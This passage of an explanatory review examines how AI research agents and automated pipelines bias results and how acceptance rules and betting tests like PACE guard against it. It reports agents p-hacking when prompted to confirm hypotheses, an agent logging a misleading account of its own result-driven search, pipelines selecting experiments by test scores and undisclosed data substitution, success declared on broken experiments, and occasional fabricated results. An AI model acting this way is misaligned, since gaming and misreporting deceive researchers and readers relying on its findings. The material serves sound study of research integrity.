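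Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's estimates as essentially unchanged, because the confidence intervals overlap. With 20 runs per prompt, this overlap is weak evidence of no change, and the seven-point rise might well be real. But it is far too small to explain a jump from 10% to 90% in the verdicts.

Their explanation is that Claude Code stopped committing in advance to a rule for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 written plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs found support for the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support.

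The totals show that this can't be the full explanation. If 18 runs supported the hypothesis and at most 12 of them lacked a rule, then at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it too. Alizadeh and colleagues found three runs in which the agent softened its criterion, once by counting more loosely after seeing the results. So a rule offers limited protection when the agent that wrote it is trying to reach a particular verdict, especially if nobody else applies the rule.

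Telling the agents what to believe had much less effect than telling them what to find. When the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 5 runs and Codex in 4, which could easily be chance. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern in nearly 5,000 runs with older models on three datasets. Compared with prompts that called the hypothesis implausible, prompts that called it plausible changed support modestly, while prompts that encouraged p-hacking raised it by 34 to 66 points. A second model audited every run and rejected 57% of those with the p-hacking prompt, but the verdicts still shifted among the runs it approved. Each of those analyses was defensible on its own, so an auditor reviewing one run at a time had little reason to reject it.

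These effects may not last from one generation of models to the next. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents played researchers with pro- or anti-immigration views. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two personas often reached opposite results, each in line with its views. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the difference disappeared. Luna is also the model that found a significant result in 98% of the trials with no effect, so an agent can ignore a persona and still choose its analysis based on the result.

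A confirmatory prompt does not always make the answer worse. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on reproducing published results, first without and then with a nudge toward the original paper's analyses. Claude Code's accuracy stayed at about 94%, and Codex's rose from 62% to 74%. The published result was the right answer in that task, so searching for it helped. On a question with no known answer, searching for an expected result would lead the agent just as readily to a wrong answer.

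### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to label thousands of texts, then run an ordinary statistical test on the labels. The choice of model and prompt gives them another degree of freedom in the analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined hypotheses for which there was no true difference. For 94.4% of them, at least one combination of model and prompt they tried produced a significant effect.

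Ordinary preregistration does little here, because the texts and the model both exist already and trying a prompt costs almost nothing. Thomas and colleagues propose to register the analysis for a model that nobody can use yet:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register all of them, along with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
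4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The rule in step 2 has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher could skip an inconvenient model and wait for the next one.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so "AI" was always wrong. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days to determine which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time.

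Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a hack if it made a model label at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or choose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. When they tried the same configurations on the next model released, 17 of the 23 review hacks and 32 of the 44 diary hacks failed. In their preregistered experiment, six of the seven hacks that worked on the model just before registration failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterward.

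The diary results are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. After a hack, the next model crossed it in 12 of 44 cases (27%). A hack on one model therefore barely predicted a hack on the next, as we would expect if most of these hacks were luck. The line is also very lenient, since a model has to choose the second day about 59% of the time for a result to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 184 combinations did. The experiment mostly shows that a second measurement removes lucky results, and it provides little evidence about a prompt that biases every model in the same direction.

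The commitment seems to matter more than the new model. Four of the six models released after registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and then searched again would often succeed. Committing has little downside. On the release dates in the study, the median wait for an eligible model was about 10 days. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

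### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Researchers can wipe an AI agent's memory and find out what it would have reported if the data had come out differently, which they cannot do with a human scientist. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u.

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. Sort them into favourable ones, where the p-value is u or lower, and the rest.
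2. Reset the agent and give it subsamples from both groups, one at a time, with the original prompt.
3. Record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ for the favourable subsamples and a₀ for the rest.
4. The corrected p-value is

u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

This is Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, the numerator is the probability that the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower *and* the agent reports it, and the denominator is the probability that the agent reports the analysis whatever its p-value. If the agent ignores the results when choosing what to report, a₁ = a₀ and the p-value stays at u.

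One of their examples uses a famous survey of fast-food restaurants conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked GPT-6 Luna for the most statistically compelling finding, and it reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. Luna chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043.

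On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies, with a treatment that could not have had an effect, it cut the rate from 97% to 5.9%. However, the corrected test misses some real effects. In trials where the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, it detected an effect 49.5% of the time, while the analyses the agents had chosen would have detected one 67.9% of the time on new data.

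An agent's log also shows what it tried, which human researchers rarely record in full. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling result because it had looked at about 30 results. The replays showed no sign that it was selecting results. But an agent's description of its own search isn't reliable. In an analysis of immigration and welfare attitudes, Luna ran six regressions and logged that the extra ones were a "breadth check", not driven by results. It then picked the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. In the replays, it chose that outcome in 15.8% of the favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others.

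Agents are cheap to run, which also makes the search larger. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted 53 models in an average run and 107 in its longest, roughly three times as many as Codex or the human teams. Users can also rerun an agent until it gives the answer they want. In Liu's experiment, two runs of the same commercial agent on identical data produced different verdicts 12% to 20% of the time.

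Replaying costs less than hiring people, but it still isn't cheap. Gunsilius and colleagues used up to 640 replays for each simulated finding and 3,000 for the restaurant example. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so they had no corrected estimate. The method also holds the prompt fixed. If a user reads a disappointing answer, rewords the request and starts a new session, replaying the new session can't reveal that part of the search.

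## What automated research pipelines report and leave out

Whereas p-hacking distorts the result of a single study, *publication bias* distorts the record of many, because journals tend to publish positive findings while null results stay unpublished. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the *file-drawer problem*. In his worst case, none of the effects in a field exist, journals print the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, and the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers.

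Rosenthal also worked out how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study's result converts into a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the effect exceeds zero. The sum of k independent z-scores, divided by √k, is a z-score for all the studies together. Adding X hidden studies that average zero leaves the sum unchanged but raises the divisor to √(k + X). The combined result stops being significant in a one-sided 5% test when it falls to 1.645, so

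X = (sum of the z-scores)² / 1.645² − k.

Ten published studies with z-scores of 2 would need about 138 unpublished null results to cancel them, and ten human teams are unlikely to have that many. But this estimate assumes that the unpublished results average zero. If journals have published the luckiest 5% of studies, the rest have an average z-score slightly below zero (about −0.11), and 59 of them are enough. Automation makes that number easy to reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had AI agents produce 117 complete computer science papers for about $1,000.

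Researchers, as well as journals, contribute to the bias against null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits of social science experiments. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before any editor saw the work. In an automated pipeline, the equivalent step is choosing which experiments go into the paper.

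*Registered Reports* address both causes. The journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the results, whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this binds the journal as well as the researcher.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since many of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. But 96% is still implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, complete reporting would produce that figure only if their studies averaged 96% power.

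### How two pipelines choose an experiment

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this step in two open-source systems that run experiments and write the paper. Agent Laboratory works through a fixed sequence of stages, from literature review to report. The AI Scientist v2, from Sakana AI, explores a branching tree of experiments. Both have a component that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues call this component the reward function.

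The research task was an invented puzzle, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the string was accepted. The test of the reward function went as follows:

1. Let the system carry out a whole project on the puzzle and log every experiment.
2. Pick five experiments that rank in the same order on training, validation and test scores.
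3. Ask the reward function to choose the best one.
4. Reverse the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now has the worst test score, and so on. Change nothing else, and ask again.

Luo and colleagues did this ten times for each of 20 projects, giving 200 choices per system before the reversal and 200 after. If the reward function did not use test scores, the reversal would not change the choices.

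| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. In about half of the reversed trials, it chose the experiment that was worst by every other measure.

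When a system uses the test set to choose the winner, the winner's reported score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. The best score among five equally good candidates exceeds their true accuracy by about 1.16 standard errors on average. With the 10,000 test examples used here and an accuracy near 80%, that is half a percentage point at most. With 500 examples it would be about two points.

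The reversed records are artificial, however. Experiments that do very well in validation and very badly on the test set are rare, and a careful human might also hesitate to report one. The experiment shows that test scores affect the choice, but it doesn't measure how often this changes what ends up in a real paper.

### What Luo and colleagues did not find

In the same study, Luo and colleagues looked for more blatant misconduct and mostly didn't find it. To catch a system training on the test data, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hadn't trained on that data should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had learned the wrong labels from the test set.

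Neither system did this in any of its 20 runs. But five runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit, four of them between 97% and 100%, because the system had either used only part of the data it was given or generated new data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't disclose it either. Without that disclosure, a reader who sees a 100% score can't know that the system replaced the benchmark.

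Luo and colleagues also offered the systems two equally sensible accuracy measures, then corrupted the test labels so that one looked worse. They found no tendency to report the more flattering measure. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse, so the order of the list seems to have mattered more than the results. When the colour-based measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory left it out in three of the ten runs where it looked bad and in none of the ten where it looked good. This is a small hint of selective reporting, but the difference could easily be chance.

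The systems' choice of benchmarks was less reassuring. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 datasets, it picked from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time.

Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify papers whose results had been selected after the fact. Given only the paper, it flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the others, barely better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%. The logs help because they include the experiments that the paper leaves out. Even then, if one project in ten had the flaw, nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

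### Success declared on broken experiments

Pipelines sometimes report success even when the experiment is broken. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and used Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers. They tried four research ideas, and three failed.

Trehan and Chopra report that the models consistently declared success despite clear failures. When results were too broken to support a conclusion, the models wrote up a few positive indicators and ignored the rest. Trehan and Chopra traced this to a design fault. The agent that evaluated each experiment relied on summary reports written during the experiment rather than on the raw logs, so an optimistic summary could pass from stage to stage unchecked. They also suspect that training models to be agreeable contributes to the problem, but they didn't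 test that.

The evidence is mixed and consists of observations from four projects, without counts. In one project on world models, which learn to predict their environment, the code fed the system zeros instead of its real rewards, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The evaluation agent reported that the baseline was performing 95% below its established level and that the experiment hadn't met the conditions for a valid test. That conclusion was right, because a failed run provides no evidence about the idea being tested.

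In the fourth project, a person had to point out the degenerate outputs. The project tried to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, by sampling several answers to each prompt and measuring how much their meanings differed. The agents expected a jailbreak to produce a mixture of refusals and compliance. But the detector missed between 85% and 98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refuse in almost the same words every time, so their answers look consistent.

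When the first experiment failed, one of the agents refocused the project on why the detector had failed. The first new hypothesis, that simpler methods would beat the detector, largely restated what the agents had just seen. Others called for new tests, including whether the failure would recur on a second benchmark, which it did. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. This pipeline could therefore turn a null result into a finished paper, although people still had to tone down the claims.

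### Agents that gave up their marketable claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the view that agents always find something. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate funds for computing. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built for. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

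They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting experiments to improve the story. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the tests went badly. The agent working on personas gave up its planned main claim, that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, after an early null result. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned its new main claim too. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught all five.

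Before seeing any results, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had instead predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. A second run of the tables project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended with hypotheses registered in advance and a negative finding.

The agents reached their negative findings far too quickly. The agent on the tables project considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents had relied largely on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Their tests were too weak to detect a real effect, but the agents reported the results as evidence that there was none.

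Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues didn't count it as such, because they reserved the term for a paper that deceives its evaluator into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it also raises the question of whether the agents believed their negative results or just needed something to submit. The task required a paper and didn't let the agents abstain by answering "we don't know yet", which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have pushed the agent toward a negative result. But if the agents were trying to game the review, they did it badly. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and both agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent.

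Two projects are too few to establish how agents usually behave. These agents also used newer models than the systems Luo and colleagues tested, and they worked on different tasks. An agent may honestly abandon a hypothesis that fails outright, but still pick the experiment with the highest test score when it has five that work.

### What the venues rewarded

An AI-written paper with a negative result has also passed ordinary peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The paper tested a penalty intended to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways and reported no reliable improvement.

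The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning, and Sakana AI had given the system a broad topic that fitted it. A method that didn't work was therefore a suitable subject, and the acceptance is evidence that a pipeline can write up a null result for a venue meant for such results. It doesn't show whether the same system would report a null result to a venue that favors improvements, and the system's heavy reliance on test scores gives some reason to doubt that it would.

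Success stories about such systems can also leave out failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheap AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Sakana AI did disclose that two of its three submissions were unsuccessful. But according to Trehan and Chopra, people chose the ideas for those three papers from about 40 that the system generated, so one acceptance in three overstates how often the system would succeed unaided.

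AI reviewers may rate null results more favorably than human reviewers do. At Agents4Science, one AI reviewer gave the jailbreak paper 6, a strong accept, and identified no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer gave it 4, a borderline accept, and wrote that its significance would have been higher if it had also explored alternatives. The AI reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' 117 papers also tended to treat honesty about negative results as a strength. Zhang and colleagues thought human reviewers wouldn't have.

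This could help to correct publication bias, as long as the reviewer also checks whether the experiment could have found anything. In that study, OpenAI's Codex wrote the most honest papers. Only 5% had results or settings that didn't match the underlying files, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But 41% of the Codex papers had too little evidence, often because Codex had described the work as a pilot study. A reviewer who rewards honesty alone would encourage more papers like these. Even so, they are better than papers with fabricated results, which Claude Code occasionally produced when an experiment failed, according to Zhang and colleagues.

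### Models trained on a literature short of null results

Language models learn about science largely from published work, so they inherit its bias. Chauhan measures this bias with the *null result gap*, defined as

share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate.

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92%. The second is about 36%, from a well-known attempt to repeat 100 studies, so the gap is 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points for drug discovery and 35 for cancer biology. These gaps probably include more than missing null results, because a replication can also fail when the original finding was true, for instance if the new study was too small.

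An AI system can make the bias worse even if every source it cites is real. Chauhan's example is *ego depletion*, the theory that using willpower leaves people with less of it. Many early papers supported it, but a large preregistered replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little sign of the effect. Suppose someone asks an AI system for ways to improve self-control:

1. The search step looks for papers similar to the question and finds mostly the early positive ones. Negative findings are less likely to appear in titles and abstracts, so they are harder to find.
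2. The writing step turns these papers into a confident proposal.
3. An automated reviewer approves the proposal because it is fluent and has plenty of citations.

Chauhan assigns multipliers of 1.4 to searching, 1.3 to writing and 1.2 to reviewing, and concludes that a pipeline can amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. The mechanism is plausible, but its size is unknown. The 2.18 figure deserves little weight because Chauhan chose the multipliers with related research in mind but did not measure them in any working pipeline. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation could never show that a pipeline reduces the bias.

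There is better evidence that current models rarely predict a null result. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the background and central puzzle from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses, then counted how often a model predicted no effect, no relationship or no difference.

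The human authors predicted an absence in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted an absence, none of the models did. Giving the models a fuller introduction or web access didn't close the gap. Models not yet trained to follow instructions were not consistently better, which is some evidence against the idea that the gap merely reflects a trained tendency to please users. The authors may also have already seen preliminary results, an advantage that no prompt could supply.

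Predicting that something will have no effect is different from reporting that it had none. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also began with positive hypotheses, and they abandoned them readily, perhaps too readily. Bao and colleagues measured a bias in the choice of questions. A pipeline with this bias would seldom set out to show that something makes no difference, which usually takes a larger study than an agent will run without planning to.

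The models were also lenient judges. More than 5,000 of the preprints' authors rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but AI judges placed nearly all of the same hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale. The AI judges also preferred AI-written hypotheses to the authors' own. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. A pipeline that uses such a judge to filter its ideas will reject few of them.

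Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI may be the cause but doesn't establish it. AI polishing alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because when the researchers had a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the proportion of null statements stayed the same. They couldn't tell which of the newer papers involved AI in more than polishing. An abstract may also leave out a null result that appears in the full text.

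If null results are missing from the training data, one remedy is to record them. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search, which would extend existing clinical trial registries. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with its confidence interval, any preregistration and the source of the data. Journals would also require AI-written papers to state what share of the system's sources reported negative results.

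Filling a database of failed experiments would take an automated pipeline little extra work, since it already logs its failures. The confidence interval is the most important field, because without it a model couldn't distinguish a bad idea that was carefully tested from a good one whose test was too weak to detect an effect.

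## Testing one change before keeping it

An acceptance rule can keep the current version unless the evidence favours the candidate. A null result then needs no special handling, because the loop rejects the candidate by default. These rules differ in how much evidence they require and how much work it takes to gather.

### Rerunning the doubtful cases

The simplest such rule compares a gain with the noise floor. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, use it in a system where several agents work on one shared incumbent. A false acceptance would distort every agent's later comparisons, a problem they call "champion pollution". If Δ is the candidate's gain over the incumbent and σ is the standard deviation of single runs, the rule is:

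- If Δ is above 2σ, accept the candidate.
- If Δ is between 0 and 2σ, run the candidate again with another seed, and accept it only if both runs beat the incumbent.
- If Δ is zero or negative, reject the candidate.

The system doesn't spend any runs just on estimating σ. Each rerun produces two scores for the same code, and after n such pairs (at least three), the estimate is

σ = √(sum of the squared differences / 2n).

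The system fixes this value after five pairs. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimated value.

The rule is also looser than "2σ" suggests. Suppose a candidate is as good as the incumbent, whose stored score comes from one ordinary run. The candidate's two runs both beat that score when it is the worst of the three, which happens a third of the time. First runs above 2σ add about one percentage point, so the rule accepts about 34% of such candidates, compared with 50% for keep-if-better. It also rejects a real improvement without a second run if the first is unlucky.

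In one experiment, the agents tuned the autoresearch script, starting from a version that 50 earlier experiments had improved. They accepted 7 of 93 candidates and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte. That gain is nearly seven times the noise floor of 0.0007 that Gao and colleagues measured, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But one of the seven accepted candidates was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which seems to be a new measurement of the old code.

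Ordinary autoresearch kept nothing in 100 experiments from the same starting point. The acceptance rule can't explain this, because keep-if-better accepts everything the stricter rule would on the same scores. The agents' wider range of ideas is a more likely reason, although each system had only one run.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, let the search run on single scores and do the careful testing afterwards. Their agent tunes the training of spacecraft controllers, and the loop labels each result "confirmed", "within noise" or "regressed". When the search ends, the system does the following:

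1. Rerun the best few configurations with seeds the search never used.
2. Accept a configuration only if its average over these new runs beats the baseline's average by at least 2σ, and every run meets the safety constraints.
3. Return each edited setting to its default, one at a time, to find out which edits the gain depends on.
4. Remove the edits that seem useless, then test the simplified version again with new seeds.

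With five runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.63σ, so a gain of 2σ is more than three standard errors. A 2σ threshold is therefore much stricter for these averages than for single runs.

On one problem, steering a spacecraft to a meeting point, the final gain was about 15σ. Five edits clearly mattered, and four made no detectable difference when the system reversed them one at a time. Reversing all four together made the result worse, so the system kept them. Testing edits individually can't detect those that matter only in combination.

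Jain and Linares also let the search end without success. The loop stops if six runs in a row fail to beat the earlier best by more than the noise. The agent may also stop before reaching its target once it has completed at least six experiments and varied at least four aspects of the setup. It must not claim to have reached the target when it hasn't.

### Significance tests for records

The nanoGPT speedrun requires statistical evidence for any claimed record. The rules in *modded nanogpt* set a target validation loss of 3.28 nats (a unit of prediction error). Entrants must submit enough training runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than the target.

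The number of runs needed depends on the noise. Suppose an entrant submits eight runs with a standard deviation of 0.0014 nats. The average then has to be about 0.0015 below the target, because

2.998 × 0.0014 / √8 ≈ 0.0015,

where 2.998 is the one-sided 1% threshold of Student's t-distribution for eight runs. An entry that averages exactly 3.28 fails.

This test shows that a faster method still trains a good enough model, but it doesn't test the speed gain itself. The project lists one record at 2.933 minutes and again at 2.997 minutes, after re-timing under updated rules. A new record that is a second or two faster could therefore be faster only because of how the organisers timed it.

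Parameter Golf is an OpenAI contest to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. According to its help page, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and the runs have to show this at p < 0.01. A method that is better by exactly 0.005 nats will therefore pass only about 1% of the time. The rule excludes gains due to chance and real gains that are too small to matter. The organisers waive it for changes that only make the same computation faster.

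One purpose of these tests is to prevent *seed hacking*, which means trying random seeds until one gives a good score. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on the speedrun's optimizer track, says this is why results there have to clear a statistical noise floor.

Testing every idea this thoroughly would take a lot of compute, so a quick first test helps. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an entrant's account of a speedrun record, describes trying each idea once and then doing eight runs of each one that passed. About a third of the ideas failed the first test. One made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 nats too high, nearly 30 times the noise floor of about 0.0014. A single run is enough to reject a change that bad, even though it can't establish a small gain.

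### PACE and testing by betting

The speedrun's test assumes that entrants choose the number of runs before seeing the results. If they add runs until the average looks good enough, the false-positive rate rises, as it did in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues when researchers could add participants after a disappointing test. Stopping early would still be useful in a loop, because many candidates are clearly good or bad after a few examples.

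PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) makes early stopping safe by treating the test as a series of bets. Here, α is the permitted probability of accepting a candidate that isn't better, and λ is the share of the current wealth that PACE stakes on each bet. ZayxShawn uses α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, which gives the following procedure:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give the incumbent and the candidate the same problem. If both are right or both are wrong, discard the result and take another problem.
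3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ, or 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 1 − λ, or 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20.
5. If the problems run out first, keep the incumbent.

As in the paired tests described earlier, discarding ties loses nothing, because they favour neither version.

Stopping early is valid for the same reason that a gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to leave:

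1. If the candidate is no better, it wins at most half of the disagreements. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the expected wealth never rises above the initial 1.
2. Stopping the moment the wealth reaches 20 doesn't change this. The expected wealth at the end is still at most 1.
3. Wealth can't be negative. If it reaches 20 with probability q, the expected wealth at the end is therefore at least 20q.
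4. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%.

This result is a case of *Ville's inequality*. It holds however often PACE checks the wealth, even if it checks after every problem.

Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, because 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Each loss halves the wealth, and it takes about 1.7 wins to make up for it:

| Losses | Wins needed | Share of disagreements won |
|---|---|---|
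| 0 | 8 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 11 | 85% |
| 5 | 16 | 76% |
| 10 | 25 | 71% |

### Why PACE rejects small gains

A candidate can be better than the incumbent and still tend to lose wealth. If it wins a share p of the disagreements, its wealth grows in the long run only if

p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > 0,

which requires p to be above about 63%. When two versions disagree on 10% of problems, winning 63% of the disagreements corresponds to a gain of 2.6 percentage points in accuracy.

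A candidate that gains one point at the same rate of disagreement wins only 55% of the disagreements. Its wealth tends to shrink, so even with an unlimited supply of problems, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most about 16%.

Smaller bets would help. With λ = 0.1, wealth grows if the candidate wins more than 52.5% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 55% would need roughly 600 disagreements, or about 6,000 problems, for wealth to reach 20. But a candidate that wins every disagreement would need 32 wins instead of eight. The best bet for a win rate of p is 2p − 1, so the designer has to decide in advance what size of gain is worth finding, or use a method that adjusts the bet as results come in.

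The size of the evaluation set matters even more in the published experiments, which used 40 problems. If each candidate is tested on each problem only once, it has to win at least eight more problems than it loses to reach a wealth of 20. That is a measured gain of at least 20 percentage points, so PACE would have had to reject any smaller gain.

### What PACE kept and rejected

ZayxShawn compared PACE with keep-if-better in two experiments in which one language model edited the instructions given to small Qwen2.5 models. In the first, the initial instructions included a deliberately harmful line, and removing it would greatly improve the model's math. In the second, described earlier, no large improvement was available.

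| Real gain available? | Model size (parameters) | Edits kept per run, keep-if-better | Edits kept per run, PACE | Accuracy change in points, keep-if-better | Accuracy change in points, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 1.0 | +57 | +57 |
| Yes | 3 billion | 3.0 | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No | 3 billion | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

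When one edit offered a real gain, PACE kept that edit in every run and kept no others. Keep-if-better also found large gains, but 30% to 42% of the edits it kept were false acceptances. With the larger model, its final gains had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE, because a harmful edit sometimes undid much of the improvement. The 20-point difference between the two methods' averages could still be due to chance.

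PACE also needed fewer problem evaluations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used 1,712 per run, compared with 2,080 for keep-if-better, because it could stop as soon as a candidate had enough wins.

With no large gain to find, PACE almost always kept the incumbent. Keep-if-better lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about five points. It also lowered the middle model's by three points, but that could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between runs was seven points. The largest model's accuracy did not change after about 13 edits per run.

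These experiments were small, with five runs per model when a gain was available, three when it wasn't, and only 120 problems to audit each accepted edit. None of PACE's ten acceptances in the first experiment were false, but that result is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 26%. The models were tiny by late-2026 standards, and the loop edited only their instructions.

The experiments also don't show that betting is better than a simpler test. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well when the gain was large, and it too kept fewer than one edit per run when there was no gain to find. Most of the benefit came from requiring evidence before keeping an edit, and betting mainly adds the freedom to stop early.

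Removing a milder version of the harmful line was worth about 18 points. Keep-if-better gained the full 18, although 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. PACE made no false acceptances, but its caution limited its gain to 14. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than accepting a useless change.

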